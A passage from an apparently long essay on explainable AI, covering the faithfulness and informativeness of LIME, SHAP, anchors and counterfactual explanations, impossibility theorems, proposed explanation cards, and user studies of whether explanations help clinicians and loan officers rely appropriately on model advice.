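Rudin's first step is convincing for surrogates. The tree with three questions reproduces all eight of the bank's decisions, so the bank could use the tree and retire the formula. But many explanations are not models. "With savings, you would have got the loan" is true of the bank's model but could not replace it. A complete explanation also need not be readable. Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that printing all of a neural network's weights and activations would count as an explanation from the inside, though a useless one. So if no readable model could replace a given model, Rudin's first two steps rule out a readable and perfectly accurate account of the whole model, but not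 true statements about parts of its behaviour.

Some methods fall short of the 90% in the third step. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a comparison by Lakkaraju and others in which the best method only approached 85% agreement and LIME often did worse. An average also doesn't show who gets the wrong explanations. If a bank refuses one applicant in ten, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 90% but is wrong about every refused applicant, and these are the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

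The fourth step is only partly right. If a surrogate's output differs from the model's, anyone who can see both outputs knows that the surrogate has failed in that case. The job tree would approve the applicant whom the bank refused, so a loan officer would see that the tree cannot explain the refusal. Users have no such warning when the outputs match for different reasons, as they do for nearly everyone with the river tree. These failures don't lower fidelity, so a fidelity of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the explanations are true. Sheh and Monteath note that users may be unable to tell an explanation constructed afterwards from one that comes from the decision process itself. The argument is therefore stronger if its fourth step is about faithfulness.

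The conclusion about the black box also assumes that the user trusted it because of the explanation. A hospital might instead rely on a program because it has done well on thousands of scans with known diagnoses. Schuster and Boge mention this alternative, but add that it is unclear how much of this evidence is enough and how varied it must be.

### Summaries, idealisations and local claims

One reply to Rudin is that a summary can be true without being complete. Rudin largely accepts this and proposes calling such results "trends" or "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. "Younger defendants tend to get higher COMPAS scores" is a true summary that an auditor could use. But "people north of the river get more loans" is also a true summary of the bank's decisions, and most readers would take it as a reason. The reply works as long as nobody presents the summary as the reason for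 a decision, but a refused applicant is usually asking for that reason.

A more ambitious reply is that scientists often explain things with falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet it explains why a balloon expands as it rises. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. According to Sullivan, the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that methods such as LIME idealise a black box in much the same way, by simplifying it and drawing attention to the features that made a difference.

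Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but thinks that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. The gas law works because its distortions make little difference. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles have almost no effect, and physicists can confirm this by adding correction terms and watching them shrink. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads could spread only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms could spread much further. This simplified the computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the distortion was later removed.

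Sullivan tells the two kinds of case apart with a test adapted from the philosopher Michael Strevens. The test is to remove everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the model still makes the same decision. In the loan example, the LIME-style explanation limited to two features leaves out either savings or the default, depending on σ. Both versions fail, because changing either feature alone would have got the applicant the loan. The anchor, "no savings and a past default", passes, because the bank would refuse such a person with or without a job.

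Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this test to LIME or SHAP, though an anchor's precision measures something very close to it. A less strict version of the test requires only that the decision stay the same with a high enough probability. Sullivan thinks this could be adequate for engineers looking for faults, but not for people who want the actual reason for a decision about them. The comparison with physics has another weak point. Physicists know when the gas law stops working, and they have other equations for those conditions. People who receive AI explanations often don't know that there is any distortion, let alone where it is.

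The third reply is that a claim about one case only has to be true of that case. It works best of the three when someone can check the claim by running the model. A bank can re-enter the applicant's data with more savings and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the counterfactual is true, however complicated the model is. Sullivan's worry about counterfactuals is that somebody has to choose which of the many true ones to show. The reply is weaker for LIME, whose claims are about a neighbourhood that the user has to define. We may also learn very little about the next applicant from a true claim about this one, and theorems on attribution methods make this limit precise.

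All three replies are about whether an explanation is true of the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, warn against reading a faithful explanation as a discovery about the world. A model can predict an outcome reliably by a different process from the one that produces it in the world, and a faithful explanation then describes only the model's process. They argue that even perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness would not close this gap, because neither is measured against the structure of the world. Reliability and faithfulness can together provide a hypothesis for scientists to test by other means. The gap matters a great deal to a doctor who takes a heatmap on a scan as evidence of where the disease is, but it matters little to a refused applicant who wants to know why the bank's model rejected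 the application.

### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers have looked for ways to test faithfulness without knowing the right explanation in advance. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, starts from the requirement that if an explanation depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the explanation.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map even with the upper layers randomised. Its maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects.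 A simple edge detector, which involves no trained network, produced similar pictures.

In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them, until accuracy on the training set passed 95%. For handwritten digits, integrated gradients still gave a recognisable digit, although its shape now had nothing to do with its label. Part of the reason is that the method multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. With a black baseline, the black background gets zero whatever the network has learned, so the digit stands out.

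These checks became widely used, but later work showed that people could read too much into them. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that uninformative maps resembling random noise can get excellent scores, because noise changes every time. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's activity in place, so even a good explanation should not change completely. A method that fails badly is still suspect, since its maps evidently depend little on what the network learned, but passing shows at most that a method's output depends on the model.

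Another common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. But a photograph with large grey patches is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may fall simply because the picture is strange. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by first training the network further on randomly masked inputs and then limiting how much the test removes. The paper also tests the measure itself by making explanations progressively worse with added noise and checking whether the scores put them in the right order.

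A third approach is to build models whose workings are known, as the loan formula's are. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Emami and colleagues, 2025) pairs datasets with small neural networks with known behaviours, such as features that interact or cancel each other out, so researchers know what a good attribution should look like. This is the most direct test of faithfulness, but a method that explains such a network well may still fail on a large one whose behaviour nobody designed.

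Some tests instead compare an explanation with human judgement, for instance by checking whether a heatmap covers the area a radiologist marked. Oh and Jin point out that this works only if the model already relies on what the radiologist sees. A faithful heatmap for the chest X-ray network that responded to the word "portable" would highlight that word and score poorly. Selbæk and Hammer judged explanations by how well they predicted real outcomes, and a faithful explanation of a bad model would do badly on that measure too.

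### When methods disagree

Someone with a real model and no benchmark can at least run several methods and compare the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often the results agree. It compares six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets of tables, text and images. One measure is the share of the most important features that two explanations have in common. Stricter measures also require the features to be in the same order or to have the same sign. In the loan example, SHAP and the LIME-style fit agree on the signs of two features out of three.

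The methods often disagreed. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 84% had seen them disagree. In a separate online study, they showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Most had no principled way to decide. Some favoured a method because they knew its theory or it was newer, and others because its explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model is behaving unexpectedly.

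Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the explanations is false, because two methods may measure different things, as SHAP and LIME did with the applicant's savings. Fleisher (2023) considers disagreement one of the biggest problems for explanation methods and responds with the comparison to science, treating each method as producing its own idealised model of the black box. Scientists do use several idealised models of one phenomenon, but they generally know what each is for, while a loan officer with two bar charts usually doesn't.

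Agreement between methods would be more reassuring if they were independent. Schuster and Boge start from the biologist Richard Levins's remark that "truth is the intersection of independent lies." If methods with different weaknesses give the same result, the result is probably not due to any one weakness. But Schuster and Boge warn that all the methods could agree and still be wrong. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for instance, work in much the same way, so they are likely to share some errors. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that many local methods can be understood as approximating the model near one input.

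Schuster and Boge therefore want a method's agreement with others to count only if the method itself gives consistent explanations when applied in slightly different but relevantly similar ways. The LIME-style explanation with two features fails this test for the loan applicant, since a small change in σ replaces the default with savings in the explanation. They acknowledge that consistency is not enough either. Guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation tests because its explanations stayed very consistent when they should have changed.

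These checks also rely on nobody trying to defeat them. A provider can design a model so that its explanations look harmless, and an outsider who sees only the explanations may have no way to detect this.

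## How much a true explanation tells

An honest provider can give a true explanation that still leaves the recipient unable to predict what the model would do in any other case. The refused loan applicant wants to know whether having savings would be enough to get the loan. The SHAP values of +17.5 for the job, −12.5 for savings and −12.5 for the default are correct, but a lender with quite different rules could produce the same three numbers.

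### A second lender

Suppose a second lender takes the bank's scores, subtracts 8 points for people who differ from this applicant on exactly one of the three features, and adds 8 for people who differ on exactly two. Everyone else keeps the bank's score, and the threshold is still 50.

| Job | Savings | Past default | Bank | Second lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **yes** | **no** | **yes** | **25, refuse** | **25, refuse** |
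| no | no | yes | −5, refuse | −13, refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 55, approve | 47, refuse |
| yes | no | no | 50, approve | 42, refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 5, refuse | 13, refuse |
| no | no | no | 20, refuse | 28, refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 80, approve | 88, approve |
| no | yes | no | 30, refuse | 30, refuse |

Both lenders give the applicant the same score, 25, and the same SHAP values. The adjustment lowers the scores of three kinds of applicant by 8 points and raises those of three others by 8, so the average stays at 32.5. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average among the features. The adjustment leaves that difference unchanged, so any changes in the three SHAP values must add up to zero. The adjustment also depends on the three features in the same way, so the changes must be equal, and each is therefore zero.

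At the bank, either savings or a clean record would be enough to get the loan. At the second lender, savings give 47 points and a cleared default gives 42, so neither alone is enough. Someone who has only the score and the SHAP values cannot tell which lender they are dealing with.

The adjustment also shows that a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still affect the score. If the model consisted only of this adjustment, every feature would have a SHAP value of zero for this applicant, even though changing any one of them would lower the score by 8 points.

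A counterfactual would distinguish these two lenders, because "with savings, you would have got the loan" is true only of the bank. But it shows the bank's decision for only one kind of applicant, and any number of other lenders could make the same decision about those applicants while treating others differently.

### A definition of informativeness

Günther and colleagues turn this sort of comparison into a definition. They begin with a class of functions, F, which represents what the recipient already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree with at most ten levels of questions. Within F they compare two sets:

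- F_predict contains the functions that give this input the same output as the model.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict that also fit the explanation.

For the SHAP values above, the bank and the second lender are both in F_explain.

If F_explain is smaller than F_predict, the explanation has ruled something out, but this may not be useful. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An applicant with an income of $50,000 who learns that the gradient is zero can rule out trees with a threshold at exactly $50,000, but not trees with a threshold one cent lower.

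Günther and colleagues therefore require the difference to show up in predictions. Draw a random sample S of n inputs, and list every combination of outputs that the functions in each set could give them. Call these lists F_predict|S and F_explain|S. The explanation is informative if

P(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

In words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation leaves fewer combinations possible than the prediction alone did.

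An explanation can be faithful without being informative. "The model gave you 25 points because its output for you was 25" is faithful but uninformative. How informative an explanation is also depends on what the recipient already knows. If the recipient knows that the model is a weighted sum of the features, its gradient and a single output are enough to determine the whole model, but if they also know the weights, the gradient adds nothing.

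The two lenders show the idea behind the theorems that follow but don't prove them, because they are only one pair of models and an uninformative explanation has to leave every combination of predictions possible. With three yes-or-no features, SHAP is informative. For example, the applicant can rule out a lender that gives everybody 25 points, because its SHAP values would all be zero. More generally, the three SHAP values give three equations that the other seven scores have to satisfy. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid.

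### Which explanations pass

The results are much worse for richer classes of models. These are the main ones, all for data in tables:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a cap on its slope; any polynomial | the slope is capped and can change only at a limited rate; the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
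| SHAP, interventional version | a decision tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, one per feature | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 100% | – | the model is a decision tree, even a very deep one |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a decision tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | the tree has limited depth; the output changes at a limited rate and the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
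| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | – | the model is any of the kinds in the row above |

The proofs of the negative results all start with any finite sample of people and any scores that a model in the class could give them. They then show that some other model in the class gives those people the same scores and also produces the explanation in question. This is easy for gradients, because a differentiable function can bend sharply in a tiny region around the applicant that contains nobody in the sample.

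The argument is less obvious for SHAP, which depends on much more than the model's outputs near the applicant. SHAP combines some of the applicant's values with other people's, so it depends on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. But if income and age are measured finely enough, a random person shares no exact value with the applicant. A deep tree can therefore put each person in the sample into a tiny leaf of their own, with any score, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with at most K levels has at most 2^K leaves, and once people in the sample occupy all of them, the tree can no longer produce every explanation.

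Perhaps the most surprising result is for sums of trees, where each feature contributes separately. SHAP recovers every contribution exactly, apart from a constant, but it is still uninformative because the contribution of an income of $50,000 can be very different from that of $50,001.

Anchors with exactly 100% precision and counterfactuals guaranteed to be the nearest are more informative because they describe a whole region. Everyone covered by such an anchor gets the same decision as the applicant, and so does everyone closer to the applicant than the nearest counterfactual. Practical software doesn't guarantee either property, because it estimates an anchor's precision from samples and searches for counterfactuals with shortcuts that can miss the nearest one.

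### How much the theorems prove

The negative results remain relevant even though every real decision tree has a finite depth. A recipient can use the depth limit only if someone discloses it, and a loose limit is of little use. A tree with 20 levels can have over a million leaves, so the proof establishes a restriction only on samples of about a million people. The definition does not measure how informative an explanation is, and Günther and colleagues leave that for future research.

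The definition is also very strict about what counts as information. If an anchor has a precision of 95%, then 95% of the people it covers, weighted by how common they are, get the same decision as the applicant. Most of us would call this useful, but under the definition it gives no information if the tree can be arbitrarily deep, because everyone in any particular sample could belong to the other 5%. The theorems rule out drawing conclusions with certainty, but many reasonable conclusions are uncertain.

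By this standard, more explanations do not help either, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided that the anchors do not overlap. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiment, predictors rebuilt from many explanations did nearly as well as the original models. This does not contradict the theorems, because the experiment measured average success on ordinary trained models, while the theorems are about what follows for every model in a class. Günther and colleagues would like to extend their framework to conclusions that are only highly probable.

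I therefore think SHAP values can still be useful to an engineer despite the theorems, and Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can help with exploring data or debugging code. But the theorems do show that a refused applicant who gets only a list of SHAP values from an unknown model has no guarantee about what would happen after any change.

### Predicting the effect of a change

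In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) begin by asking whether raising a feature a little would raise or lower the score, as a recipient might well ask. Their theorem covers every feature attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it gives the features add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for some baseline, which can be a single input or a sample of people. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

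Suppose someone has a rule for answering the question from the attribution, such as "a positive value means that raising the feature helps". The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right among models where raising the feature raises the score. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right among models where raising the feature lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule

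specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing does just as well. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a model scores people only on their savings. An applicant with $5,000 gets 40 points, and the average is 30. Completeness then requires a value of +10 for savings, whatever happens to the score at $4,000 or $6,000. The score could rise or fall with savings around $5,000, and the average would still be 30 if people with far more or far less got suitable scores. Savings gets +10 in both cases, so no rule that uses only this number can distinguish them. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because savings must get the same value as before when such a model happens to use only savings.

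The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that some of the baseline lies outside the range in question, and that the class of models includes functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

Like the results on informativeness, this one concerns the worst case, and ordinary training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions revealed which direction of change raised the output, and which features the output was especially sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables,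 but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

Some of this failure arises because the experiment treats a positive SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature helps. SHAP values don't measure that, as the negative value for the loan applicant's savings shows. But people do use them to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

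Gradients correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes, but how small depends on the model. Someone who knows only that the model is differentiable cannot tell whether a change of $100 is small enough. Gradients can therefore do well in some of these experiments and still count as uninformative for differentiable functions in general.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. If a loan officer re-enters the application with savings, the bank's model returns 55 and the second lender's returns 47, so the officer has the answer without any attribution.

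Questions about a range of values take more runs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model's output ever changes by more than ε when a feature changes by up to δ. The engineer can try n random values in that range and look for a large enough change. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance.

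The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have an over 90% chance of answering the same question. A hospital's engineers may be able to do that many, but the method soon becomes impractical for whole images. Like explanations, direct queries also depend on a limit on the model, here L. Without one, the model could behave differently between any two values that the engineer tried.

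For applicants and other outsiders, this remedy works only if the provider answers their questions or lets them submit test cases.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Many explanations reach people as a ranking, with the most important reason first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all of these properties:

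- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete, meaning that it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" has nothing to do here with values adding up to a total, as it does in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

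The proof is four lines long. Suppose salary and bonus are so closely correlated that one training run produces a model that relies more on salary, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on bonus. A complete ranking has to put one first, say salary. If the ranking is stable, it puts salary first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second model.

Such pairs of models arise easily in gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. If an early tree happens to use salary, it removes most of the error that bonus could also have corrected, so later trees gain less from using bonus. A different random seed can lead an early tree to use bonus instead, which leaves less error for salary to correct.

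The ranking of two correlated features is unstable only if they are also about equally useful to the model. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a well-known breast cancer dataset and compared two measurements of size, a perimeter and an area, whose correlation is 0.98. Their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models. In data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much, and none of the correlated pairs was unstable. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they examined.

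They also simulated a lender with 10,000 applications and five correlated kinds of income, including salary, bonus and overtime. They trained 25 models and compared the main reason for refusal under each. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would get a different main reason depending on the model.

A ranking can still be true of the model that produced it, even if another training run would have produced a different ranking. An applicant can reasonably ask what the bank's model relied on. But the variation between training runs limits what the applicant can do with the answer. Someone who spends a year increasing their bonus may reapply to a retrained model that relies most on salary.

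Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging their attributions, and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate. With 25 models, the simulated lender's main reasons became completely stable, and for 12.3% of applicants they included a tie between kinds of income. This takes 25 training runs instead of one. However, the average describes what such models tend to rely on, which may differ from what the model that refused the applicant relied on. A lender could give both the individual explanation and the average, with the average as a warning about how far to generalise from the individual one.

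### Explanation cards

If an explanation on its own gives too little information, the provider can add what is missing. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, short texts that accompany an explanation and state which conclusions the recipient can safely draw from it.

A counterfactual explanation does not itself guarantee several things that people tend to assume from it. If a bank advises an applicant to raise an account balance to $14,000, the applicant will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold after two years of saving. The applicant may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice.

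Günther and colleagues prove that if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual becomes informative once the provider also states a region in which it holds. The region can surround the suggested change, with the model approving everyone in it, or surround the applicant, with the model refusing everyone in it and the same change getting each of them the loan. A promise that more savings never hurt is not enough by itself, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual exactly in everything except savings, and a random sample will almost never include such a person.

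Their worked example uses a dataset of loans from southern Germany, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The model has refused an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The card adds the following:

- The advice holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other credits make no difference to the prediction.
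- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

The guarantees are easy to derive in this example because the model is a decision tree. Each question on the way to a leaf sets a limit on one feature, and everyone within all those limits gets the same decision. The advice therefore holds throughout the region set by the limits of the leaf that contains the counterfactual. To find the similar applicants, the provider looks at everyone in the refused applicant's leaf and keeps those whom the suggested change would move into the approving region.

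We can do the same for the first bank, using the tree of three questions that reproduces its decisions. If the applicant had savings, they would reach the leaf for people with a job, a past default and savings. The card could guarantee a loan to anyone who fits that description. The guarantee wouldn't cover an applicant who also cleared the default, because that person belongs to a different leaf, although the bank would give them 80 points and approve them. A region from a single leaf is safe but can leave out people the bank would approve. The odd condition about checking accounts in the German example may have a similar origin, and it doesn't mean that opening a checking account would lose the applicant the loan.

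Cards for SHAP are harder to write. Günther and colleagues give the example of a card for a doctor using a model of heart disease. It shows the SHAP values for age among the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, and the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age alone varies. If those limits are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP plot to predict the effect of age. In one of their examples, the SHAP values rose with age, but the patient's predicted risk would have fallen.

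A provider can also report how much the SHAP values vary within a region. Because they add up to the score, limits on their variation limit the score too. If a patient's score is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the SHAP values of similar patients differ from this patient's by at most 0.2 in total, all those patients score between 0.1 and 0.5. The explanation is informative because it rules out scores outside that range.

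The provider has to do the extra work of examining the model around each case and designing a card for each combination of method, purpose and audience. Text templates can automate the writing once the analysis is done. The provider must also disclose some of the model's thresholds, including the one for age in the German example, and a company that keeps its model secret may not want to.

The analysis is easiest for a single decision tree, which people might have been able to read without a card. A random forest combines many trees, so its regions are harder to find and may be tiny. If they are tiny, the applicant could at least see that on the card and would know not to rely on the advice. The guarantee also applies only to the current model. If the bank retrains the model before the applicant has saved 100 DM, it has to check the advice again or honour the old card.

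Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users, so it is unknown whether the cards would lead applicants and doctors to draw fewer wrong conclusions.

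## Whether explanations help people decide

Even a true and informative explanation does no good if a loan officer ignores or misreads it. Researchers have tested heatmaps, lists of influential features and written arguments on doctors, students and people judging the prices of used cars. In most of these experiments, people made better decisions once they saw a model's prediction, but adding an explanation made little difference. The clearest exception is a test of logical reasoning, where written explanations helped a great deal.

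### Appropriate reliance

When someone decides with advice from an AI system, there are four possible cases:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | good decision | over-reliance |
| **The person overrides it** | under-reliance | good decision, if there are only two options |

Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. They stress that such reliance requires people to tell good advice from bad, not just to agree with a system that happens to be accurate.

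Overall accuracy doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Suppose two loan officers, Ana and Ben, each decide 100 applications, and the model's advice is correct for 80 of them. Ana always follows it and gets 80 right. Ben follows 65 of the 80 good recommendations and overrides 15 of the 20 bad ones, so he also gets 80 right. If the economy changes and the advice is correct only half the time, Ana's score falls to 50, while Ben still gets about 78 if he follows good advice and overrides bad advice at the same rates as before.

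Trust ratings cannot replace measurements of what people do. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly without having assessed its advice, or distrust it but have to rely on it anyway. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) similarly distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable people find it) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals).

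A person who gives the same answer as the AI might have given it anyway. Many experiments therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Doctors may do better with a program that gives a diagnosis and a heatmap than they do alone, even if the heatmap contributes nothing. To test whether the heatmap helps, a trial has to compare the full program with one that gives only the diagnosis. It also has to include cases in which the program's diagnosis is wrong, so that doctors have a chance to reject bad advice.

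Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, asked 121 telehealth providers to diagnose sore throats from photographs and symptoms. Each provider judged four cases with a standard clinical score, then four with an AI prediction accompanied by the system's performance figures, a chart of the features that contributed to the prediction, or similar cases. The providers were more accurate with the AI, but the gain may not be due to the explanations, because nobody saw the prediction on its own. The researchers had also written the predictions by hand and made them all correct, so a provider who always agreed with them would have had a perfect score.

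*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, measured the effect of an AI's prediction separately from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. For each scan, they first gave their own judgement, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer, and finally saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the prediction. On average, they were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. The small gain from the heatmap could easily be due to chance. The AI alone graded 88.0% of the scans correctly.

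The counts of individual decisions show how the surgeons used the advice:

| Correct decisions by the surgeons | Alone | With prediction | With heatmap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| When the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

The AI's prediction improved the surgeons' decisions when it was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The heatmap led them to change only 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse.

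Jin and colleagues blame the heatmap's lack of medical content. Unfaithfulness is a less obvious explanation, because they had chosen this heatmap method from 16 candidates as the one that best reflected what the model computed. A heatmap shows where the model found something important, but it doesn't identify the clinical feature there or explain why that feature suggests one grade of tumour over another. A surgeon can't easily use this to tell a good prediction from a bad one. On average, the surgeons rated the map for one correct prediction 3.1 out of 10 for how well it matched their own judgement, and the map for one wrong prediction 4.1.

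The surgeons were more likely to want an explanation when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a good one would be most valuable. But the AI was wrong about only three of the 25 scans, so each surgeon had few chances to catch a mistake. The heatmap also always came last, and no comparison group took a third look at the scan without it, so some of the 13 changes might have happened anyway.

### A deliberately biased model

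A larger trial gave clinicians more mistakes to catch. Sarah Jabbour and others at the University of Michigan published it in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Each participant judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which participants saw heatmaps with the predictions.

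According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so anyone who knew how to read them could see the fault.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy under each condition:

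| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and adding heatmaps reduced that loss by about two points. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

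Part of the problem may be that the participants did not know what to look for. AuntMinnie reports that two-thirds of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased for or against some groups of patients. Someone who doesn't know that a model can diagnose pneumonia from a patient's age has little reason to be alarmed when a heatmap highlights the spine. Training might therefore make the heatmaps more useful, though this trial did not test it. The participants were also filling in a survey, and an editorial published with the trial warns that time pressure in real hospitals would probably make such errors worse.

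In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test with 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation room, where a mannequin was the patient and an experimenter played the nurse. The doctors prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe, with four kinds of explanation on the same screen, and could change their doses.

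Cameras in the doctors' glasses recorded where they looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all the difference came from looking at the recommendation. They did not clearly look at any explanation more when the advice was unsafe, though the study was too small to rule out a difference. Afterwards they rated the explanations' usefulness at an average of 3.2 out of 4, and the ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each explanation.

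Other kinds of explanation may suit doctors better than heatmaps. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They conclude that heatmaps and other attributions are more often linked to better impressions of a system than to better decisions. In several studies, decisions improved with explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts. The reviewers call all of this evidence "methodologically fragile", partly because many of the studies are small.

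### More confidence and more agreement

Unlike heatmaps, written explanations from a language model can describe what the model supposedly detected, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, revealed a prediction and its explanation in stages, as the neurosurgeon study had done. Their 27 participants were master's students, who earned money for each correct answer. They solved visual puzzles in which one panel is missing from a pattern of shapes. In one half of the experiment the explanation was a heatmap, and in the other half a paragraph from a language model. Combining the two halves, the results were:

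| | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

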